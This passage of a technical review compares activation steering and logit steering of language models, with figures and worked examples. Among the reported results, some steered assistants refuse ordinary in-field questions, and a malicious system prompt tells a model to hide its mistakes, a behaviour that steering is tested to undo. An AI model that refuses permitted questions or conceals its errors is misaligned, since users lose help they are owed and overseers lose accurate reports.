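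Eshraghi and colleagues used both, with an allowed range of 0 to 40, and added a repetition penalty that makes tokens less likely after they appear. On a subset of their toxicity test in Gemma 2 2B, switching on all three lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third. They did not test the three separately, and a repetition penalty reduces repetition by design, whatever happens to the activations. They say the gain doesn't weaken the steering because they applied the same vector in both conditions. But clamping changes how much of that vector survives, so measuring toxicity in both conditions would have been more convincing. All three were also on during the strength sweeps, and the text still collapsed beyond the bend.

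### Steering a random subset of tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues mainly propose steering only some tokens, by adding m·d at each token with probability p. Another version decides at random, once per text, whether to steer the first 32 or 64 tokens or none. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, and steering 70% kept over 75% of the gain in fear and sadness. In their toxicity experiments with Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition fell steadily as p decreased.

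The table gives the results for Gemma. The second column is the share of tokens that the program steered, and the last two are changes in the classifiers' probabilities.

| Method | Tokens steered | Drop in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, p = 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random tokens, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random tokens, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random tokens, p = 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
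| First 64 tokens, p = 0.5 | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| First 64 tokens, p = 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Steering a ninth of the tokens reduces toxicity almost half as much as steering 87% of them, but for fear, steering half of the tokens brings less than half of the gain. When about a quarter of the tokens are steered, random positions work better against toxicity and the opening tokens work better for fear. Another drawback of the block version is that it leaves half of the texts unsteered at p = 0.5.

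Sparse steering therefore loses part of the effect, but a larger m can recover it. The strength that raised fear most without spoiling the text tended to increase as p fell. Steering all of the tokens at a lower strength would also do less damage, but Eshraghi and colleagues kept m fixed in their main comparison, so they didn't test whether steering half of the tokens is any better.

One of their examples shows that a classifier can miss damage to the text. The classifier gave a fear probability of 0.98 to the continuations of "Keep in mind this" under both full and half steering towards fear. The half-steered continuation starts as a blog disclaimer, drifts into an account of catching COVID, and includes the words "I'm scared of dying so please don't die".

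### A push that depends on the activation

A random choice of tokens ignores what each token is for. Jin and colleagues instead train a small network to decide how to move each activation. Their method is called FLAS, for flow-based activation steering. The network receives the current activation, a written description of the concept and the time t, and returns a velocity u. The program follows this velocity from t = 0 to t = T in N small steps:

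hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · u(hₖ, kT/N, concept).

T acts as the steering strength. If the velocity u were a constant vector d, the result would be h + T·d, which is ordinary steering with m = T. Because u can change along the way, the path can bend. With T = 2 and N = 2, for example, each step has size 1. If the path starts at (1, 2) and the velocity there is (1, 0), the first step leads to (2, 2). If the velocity at that point is (0.5, 1), the second step leads to (2.5, 3). A single step of size 2 with the first velocity would have ended at (3, 2).

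The network also attends to earlier tokens, so it can steer two tokens differently even if they have the same activation. Jin and colleagues kept the base model's weights fixed and trained the network on about 16,000 concepts to raise the probability of answers that show the given concept. They drew T at random between 0.5 and 2 during training. An extra penalty discourages the network from using the same direction for different concepts.

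The table gives AxBench scores, from 0 to 2, on concepts that were not in the training data, all with T = 2. HyperSteer is an earlier network trained to produce a fixed vector from a description.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Steering prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

The lead over prompting is large in the smaller model but only 0.022 in the larger one. That is less than the sampling error of about 0.04 that Jin and colleagues estimated for scores in the smaller model, so the two methods are best treated as equal in the larger model.

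FLAS's greater advantage may be that it tolerates strong settings. In Gemma 2 9B, the scores of a difference-of-means vector and two other methods collapsed at higher strengths. FLAS's concept score kept rising up to T = 4, twice the largest value in training, and its fluency and relevance stayed high. In the smaller model, its fluency fell to about 0.85 out of 2 at T = 4.

The trained network can vary its direction between steps and tokens, which a fixed vector cannot do. In the smaller model, it scored 0.837 with one step and 1.015 with three, and further steps brought no significant gain. The early and late steps pointed in quite different directions, with cosines below 0.25. The direction of the total movement also varied between tokens, with an average cosine of 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

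With FLAS, generation takes 1.52 times as long in the smaller model and 1.39 times as long in the larger one. Each base model also needs its own trained network, and the two networks have 98 million and 255 million parameters. FLAS beat the steering prompt only when its training data included somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. Jin and colleagues measured only AxBench scores, which don't reflect factual accuracy. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 2B had to explain why stars are hard to see in cities while including numerical references. The steered answer mentioned 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in damages, figures that look invented, and scored 1.2. The prompted answer contained no such numbers and scored 0.

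### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues found a way to treat tokens differently that takes less computation. They train a logistic regression to separate the model's honest responses from its dishonest ones and use its weights as the steering direction. The regression also gives a boundary on the projection onto that direction, with dishonest activations mostly below it and honest ones mostly above. Both of their methods steer only tokens below the boundary.

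Steering to a target moves every token below the boundary to one fixed projection, which is the average of the honest responses plus m of their standard deviations. Mirror steering changes a projection ρ below the boundary β to

ρ + 2m(β − ρ).

Tokens farther below the boundary get a larger correction. With β = 2 and m = 1, a token at 1 moves to 3, while a token at 1.9 moves only to 2.1.

The experiment tested whether steering could overcome a system prompt that told the model to hide its mistakes or to treat distressed users dismissively. A judge rated honesty or compassion from 0 to 100, and rated coherence separately on the same scale. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B with steering applied to all tokens, including the prompt. Without steering, the model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

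| | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious system prompt | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| With the same push on every token | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| With steering to a target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| With mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

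Instruction-tuned models don't always resist steering. The vectors here came from the model's own responses under opposite system prompts, and the model already shows the behaviour when its prompt allows it. Neither is true of steering a model to mention carrots in a myth.

Mirror steering preserved MMLU accuracy best but was somewhat less effective at increasing honesty and compassion. For honesty, steering to a target reduced accuracy more than the uniform push did. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to Llama's activations on ordinary exam questions, which lie close to the honesty boundary or below it, so the method "corrects" tokens that have nothing to do with honesty. Selective steering therefore depends on correctly identifying which tokens need it. In Qwen, steering to a target left accuracy intact, but the uniform push restored more honesty, scoring 80 compared with 66 for steering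 to a target and 54 for mirror steering, with almost equal coherence.

Steering only the reply restored much less. Llama's honesty reached 38 to 42 with all three methods. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt tokens weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to answer. If so, the choice of which tokens to steer should matter just as much when a vector opposes demonstrations.

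### Repetition over several turns

They also ran conversations in which an unsteered copy of the model played the user, with 5 turns in the honesty test and 10 in the compassion test. All three methods kept the behaviour throughout, but the model repeated itself more with some methods than with others.

In the compassion test, the share of four-token sequences that recurred within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn under the uniform push, and coherence declined. The share rose less with steering to a target and stayed level with mirror steering. Repetition of earlier replies was also highest under the uniform push and lowest with mirror steering. This repetition across replies grew even without steering, as it does in most long conversations, and in the honesty test mirror steering added little to it. Repetition within replies stayed under 5% for all methods in the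 honesty test.

This agrees with the collapse of CAA in the test by Xenos and colleagues, and suggests that much of the collapse comes from steering tokens that don't need it. A reply that is already compassionate lies above the boundary, so the selective methods stop steering it, while a uniform vector is applied as strongly in the tenth turn as in the first.

Mirror steering adds negligible running time, at 61.3 milliseconds per token compared with 60.9 without steering. The preparation work is not negligible, because every new model needs its own search for the best layer, which was 26 to 29 of 80 in Llama and 32 of 64 in Qwen.

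The same mechanism could suit few-shot prompts. If demonstrations have already moved the answer's tokens above the boundary, a selective method would not steer them, which would avoid the excessive steering that comes from tuning m on bare questions. Herbster and colleagues did not test prompts with demonstrations. The method also relies on a boundary fitted to single replies. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, a conversation could reverse which answers lay on the "true" side of such a boundary, and a selective method would then steer the wrong tokens.

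## How does steering the output scores compare with steering activations?

Logit steering changes only the output scores, so no later layer processes an unusual activation, which removes one suspected cause of broken text. Its most common form amplifies the prompt's existing effect, so examples in the prompt affect it quite differently from how they affect a steering vector.

### Amplifying what the examples change

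At each step, the program runs the model twice, once with the examples in the prompt and once without them. Both runs contain the question and the answer written so far. If z_with and z_without are the two sets of logits, the program chooses the next token from

z′ = z_with + g (z_with − z_without).

At g = 0 this is ordinary few-shot prompting, and at g = 1 it doubles the change the examples make to the logits. Suppose the examples raise the logit of "Paris" from 3 to 5 and lower that of "Lyon" from 3 to 2. At g = 1 the logits become 7 and 1, so the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" grows from 3 to 6. The program appends each chosen token to both the text with the examples and the text without them, because comparing the two runs would mean little if they were continuing different answers.

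The formula comes from image generation, where classifier-free guidance makes pictures match their descriptions more closely. In 2023, two groups applied it to language models within weeks of each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, called it context-aware decoding and used it to make models rely more on their prompts. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA said that Argentina had won two World Cups even when given a document that listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. On questions whose documents contained a deliberately altered answer, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% at g = 1. In the OPT family, the gain on such questions grew with model size from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models rely more on what they memorized in training.

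Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, kept the original name and tested the method more broadly. (Their strength parameter equals 1 + g.) At g = 0.5 it improved most results on standard tests. When models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K, a small g raised accuracy and a large g lowered it. Nearly all answers kept a valid format, so a format check would have missed the drop in accuracy.

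### Multiplied evidence

For a question with two answers, the formula applies directly to the log odds, written L:

L′ = L_with + g (L_with − L_without).

The belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues supplies both terms. With N examples and no steering vector, L_with = b + γN^(1−α), and without examples L_without = b. Substituting gives

L′ = b + (1 + g) γN^(1−α).

A steering vector instead gives a·m + b + γN^(1−α). The vector adds a constant, and guidance multiplies the examples' evidence by 1 + g. The crossover point becomes

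N* = [−b / ((1 + g)γ)]^(1/(1−α)).

With the invented values used earlier (a = 1.5, b = −4, γ = 0.8, α = 0.4), setting g = 1 lowers N* from about 15 to about 5. This result comes from a fitted formula, and no one has reported it. The table extends the calculation to the probability of the demonstrated answer.

| Examples | No steering | Vector, m = 1 | Guidance, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 1.8% |
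| 4 | 10.3% | 34.0% | 42.0% |
| 15 | 51.6% | 82.7% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 99.7% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Guidance amplifies the effect of the examples in the prompt, so it does nothing without them. It overtakes the steering vector at about three examples, and its advantage in log odds keeps growing as more are added.

The two methods differ more when the aim is to resist the examples. After 128 examples, a steering vector would need a strength of m = −7.1, which is unusable, to bring the probability back to 50%. Steering the output scores with a negative g instead shrinks the evidence from the examples, and g = −0.73 would be enough. At g = −1, the program uses the logits of the run without examples.

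When the two methods are combined, the result depends on where the program adds the vector. If it adds the vector in both runs, the vector's effect cancels in the difference between them, and the log odds are a·m + b + (1 + g)γN^(1−α). With m = 1 and g = 1, the crossover would come at about two examples. If the program adds the vector only in the run with examples, guidance amplifies the vector too, so at g = 1, setting m = 1 has the effect of m = 2.

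This analysis has the same weaknesses as the belief formula, which describes averages over many prompts. If the examples push the answer to a particular question the wrong way, guidance amplifies that push too. The derivation also covers only the first word of an answer. In a longer text, the runs with and without examples both include what the model has already written. Once that text shows the demonstrated style, the run without examples will probably continue it too, so the difference between the runs should shrink, while a fixed vector would keep pushing as hard as before.

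### Choosing the second prompt

The run without examples is only one possible baseline. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses the same formula to define contrastive decoding in general, where the two sets of logits may come from different models. For few-shot prompts, the choice of baseline can decide whether the method helps.

An early test gave mixed results. In *Chain-of-Thought Augmentation with Logit Contrast for Enhanced Reasoning in Language Models*, Shim, Chek and colleagues (2024) contrasted a prompt containing eight examples with written-out reasoning against three weaker prompts: one with only the marker that starts an answer, one without the examples' questions, and one without their reasoning. With the marker-only prompt and g = 0.8, the open model Mistral 7B improved from 47.1% to 52.0% on common-sense questions but fell from 41.3%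 to 34.6% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, fell from 52.8% to 28.7% on algebra questions.

The results were also unstable. Shim and colleagues chose g = 0.8 because Mistral scored 64.6% with that setting and the third weak prompt on 200 questions from a common-sense dataset. In their main results, the same combination scored 39.2% on that dataset, while plain prompting scored 47.1%.

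In *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a better baseline for classification: a weaker prompt that keeps every label in place but replaces each text with one that belongs to another label. For example, "a dull, overlong film → negative" might become "a joyful comedy → negative". They used 16 examples and g = 1 on seven tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B.

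| Second prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary few-shot prompting) | 77.6% |
| No examples | 73.0% |
| Same texts, wrong labels | 77.3% |
| Same labels, mismatched texts | 79.4% |

Contrasting the run with examples against one without them, as in the derivation above, made the model worse. Amplifying the evidence from the examples can lower accuracy even where both runs favour the right answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits without examples and by 1 with them. At g = 1 its lead becomes 1 + (1 − 3) = −1, and the model gets the question wrong. The contrast would also amplify any bias towards certain labels that the examples carry. A prompt with the same labels in the same positions has much the same bias, so subtracting its scores leaves mainly the effect of the link between texts and labels.

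Mismatched texts produced a gain of 1.6 to 3.1 points in all six models, which ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The gain was smaller when Peng and colleagues picked examples that resembled the question, at 0.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B. They tested only classification.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes the same risk for documents in a prompt. Too much contrast disrupts the text when the model's memory and the document agree, and contrast strengthens the error when the document is wrong. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) therefore chooses which run to use at every token, based on how much the context changes the probabilities and how far the most probable token leads the second.

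### Tokens that should stay unlikely

Guidance can also promote nonsense, because it boosts tokens that the examples make more likely, even if those tokens remain very unlikely. For example, four tokens might have logits (2, 1, 0, −4) with the examples and (0, 1, 0, −8) without them. The fourth token is a bad continuation either way, but the examples raise its logit by 4 and the first token's by only 2.

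| g | Logits after guidance | First token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 0, −4) | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | (4, 1, 0, 0) | 92.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | (6, 1, 0, 4) | 87.4% | 11.8% |

At g = 3 the two tokens would be equally likely, and beyond that the model would usually write the fourth.

The common remedy is a plausibility filter, which keeps only tokens whose probability in the run with examples is at least some fraction λ of the highest probability in that run. With λ = 0.1, the cut-off here is 6.6%, so the first three tokens remain and the fourth is removed. The filter has to use the probabilities from before guidance, because at g = 2 the fourth token is the second most likely, and an ordinary sampling filter that keeps the few most probable tokens after guidance would keep it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) notes that the plausibility filter breaks the probabilistic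 interpretation of guidance but works well in practice.

In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) guide a model by contrasting a prompt that asks for a behaviour with one that asks for the opposite. They measured, with and without the filter, how often the output contained either the answer from the document or the answer from the model's memory. An output with neither is probably irrelevant or garbled. Llama 2 7B gave one of the two answers 78.9% of the time normally, 77.8% with guidance and the filter, and 30.7% with guidance alone. In the other three models, removing the filter lowered this rate by 27 to 42 points.

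A filter can't remove tokens that are plausible but wrong, so steering strength still matters. In PromptCD, the best of three settings ranks tokens the same way as g = 1. The weaker and stronger settings, which correspond to g = 0.25 and g = 4, both did worse on faithfulness to documents, honesty and refusing harmful requests.

### Effects on behaviour and accuracy

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to system prompts in five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The second run replaces the custom system prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Their tests include following format instructions, acting as a specialist assistant that should refuse questions outside its field, and playing a student who is weak or strong at mathematics. The table gives percentages for two of the models.

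| | Format instructions followed | Questions in its field accepted | Other questions refused | Mathematics accuracy as a weak student | Mathematics accuracy as a strong student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| g = 0 | 71.8 | 98.9 | 17.9 | 43.0 | 83.5 |
| g = 1 | 80.3 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 12.5 | 75.5 |
| g = 2 | 76.7 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 12.5 | 65.5 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | | | | | |
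| g = 0 | 66.9 | 88.8 | 33.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| g = 1 | 68.0 | 83.8 | 46.5 | 31.5 | 90.0 |
| g = 2 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 59.2 | 11.0 | 75.5 |

Guidance has the largest effect where the prompt alone fails. When prompted to play a weak student, Qwen still solved 91% of the problems without guidance, but solved 11% with guidance at g = 2. Guidance also lowered accuracy when the prompt asked for a strong student, by 17 to 18 points in both models.

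Following a format is closer to the models' default behavior, and a mild setting works best for it. At g = 1, all five models followed the format instructions more often, by 3.1 points on average. Dong and colleagues give 5.2 in their text, but their table doesn't support that figure. At g = 2, every model did worse than at g = 1. Stolfo and colleagues' steering vectors clearly helped only two of four models when added to written format instructions, though the models and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

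Guidance also made accuracy less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Across five phrasings of the same format instructions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without guidance and from 65.0% to 68.6% at g = 1.

Dong and colleagues write that the specialist assistant kept accepting questions in its own field, yet all five models accepted fewer of these questions as g rose. Llama at g = 2 rejected more than half of the questions it should have answered. Changing the second prompt to describe an overly helpful assistant that answers everything helped here too. Llama at g = 2 then accepted 97.1% of the questions in its field and refused 55.3% of the others.

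With PromptCD, the share of adversarial harmful requests that Llama 2 7B handled safely rose from 40.6% to 96.7%. It rose from 12.2% to 95.3% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 9.9% to 38.7% for Mistral 7B. Bi and colleagues compared these results with the unprompted model and with methods that edit its weights, but not with the safety prompt alone, so part of the gain may come from the prompt. They did test prompts alone on faithfulness to documents, and there the prompts produced most of the gain in some cases. Llama 2 7B gave the document's answer 43.4% of the time with no special prompt, 74.6% with the best prompt and 76.0% with PromptCD. PromptCD added more for Mistral 7B, which scored 46.2%, 73.4% and 86.2% in the same three conditions.

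Fluency was mostly preserved, though not in every model. On a measure based on short word sequences, Llama 2 7B rose from 7.01 to 7.29, while Llama 3 8B fell from 7.46 to 5.95 and Qwen2.5 7B from 8.01 to 6.44. One of the weight-editing methods made Llama 3 slightly safer still but reduced its fluency to 1.50.

Logit steering can also raise accuracy on hard questions when the prompt improves. In *EMO* (Xia, Tang and Deng, 2026), a larger model criticises each answer and rewrites the system prompt accordingly, without seeing the correct answer. The smaller model then answers again, while EMO amplifies the difference between its output scores under the new prompt and the previous one. After four rounds, the larger model picks the best of the five answers.

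EMO's push on a token is its strength (2.4 by default) times

p(token) × [r(token) − average r],

where p is the token's probability under the new prompt and r is the logarithm of its probability under the new prompt divided by that under the old one. The average weights each token by p. An unlikely token therefore gets hardly any push. With the four tokens above, the first token's logit would rise by 1.06 and the fourth's by 0.01. A plausibility filter acts on top of this.

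Across eight models and five groups of benchmarks, accuracy was 9.10 points higher than without any of these steps. Most of the gain came from rewriting the prompt, and logit steering added 1.53 points. Steering did better than rewriting alone in 25 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark group, tied in four and did worse in eleven. Its clearest benefit was on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 66.6%, while on GSM8K it added nothing.

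EMO's five answers take as much computation from the steered model as nine ordinary ones, so Xia and colleagues also compared EMO with picking the best of nine independent answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.2% on MMLU-Pro with EMO and 62.5% with the best of nine. Qwen3-8B scored practically the same with both methods on two of the three tests.

### A constant added to chosen words

Logit steering doesn't have to multiply anything. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, add a fixed number to the logits of words that are typical of a style, and they need no second prompt. Their method, SWAI, has two steps:

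1. Count how often each token occurs in texts with the target style and in other texts, take the difference in log odds, and divide it by its standard error. A token that occurs 30 times in 10,000 words of one kind and 10 times in 10,000 of the other scores about 3. With counts of 3 and 1, the ratio is the same but the score is only about 1.
2. At each step of the answer, take the model's 100 most probable tokens, find the half with the highest scores, and add 1.5 to their logits.

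The odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one therefore rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, whatever the prompt contains. In this respect, SWAI resembles a steering vector more than guidance. By the earlier algebra, it should help a prompt without examples as much as one with many, measured in log odds, but An and colleagues did not test this.

Researchers tested SWAI by having base versions of Llama rewrite news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers. A language model judged that Llama 3.1 8B hit the right level 37.1% of the time with a prompt and 84.5% with SWAI. The prompt is a weak baseline because its accuracy is close to chance for three levels, and an instruction-tuned model might have followed it far better. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 63–78% of SWAI's texts. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy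 fell by 28 to 46 points, so SWAI's effect depends on which words it favours.

Steering again works best in a narrow range of strengths. Adding 1.0 instead of 1.5 lowered the result to 64.7%, and adding 2.0 or 2.5 also did worse. On the news articles, perplexity fell from 12.0 with the prompt to 8.9 with SWAI, but it rose from 18.6 to 25.9 when the task was to write with a given degree of politeness. Low perplexity is weak evidence of fluency, as the repeated carrots showed, although the settings here discouraged repeated three-token sequences.

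### Computation and access

None of these four 2026 studies includes activation steering in its main comparison, so their gains can't be compared fairly with those from a steering vector. Guidance is slower because it runs the model twice for every new token, while adding a vector takes almost no time. Bi and colleagues found that guidance took 1.65 to 1.8 times the usual time per token.

For a long few-shot prompt, the second run can add little computation because it skips the context. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) compares the number of tokens the model processes. With c tokens of context, x of question and y of answer, ordinary decoding takes c + x + y and guidance takes c + 2x + 2y. With 10,000 tokens of examples, a question of 50 and an answer of 200, the total rises from 10,250 to 10,500. The mismatched examples of Peng and colleagues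 lose this advantage because their second prompt is as long as the first. SWAI avoids a second run but needs labelled texts for each style.

Guidance doesn't require access to activations, a vector or a search for the best layer, but it does need the scores of the possible next tokens at every step, which is why Dong and colleagues used open-weight models. Even where the scores are available, few people use guidance when running language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). DIAL, the small network trained to imitate logit steering, needs only one run per token, but it requires training and access to the model's internals.
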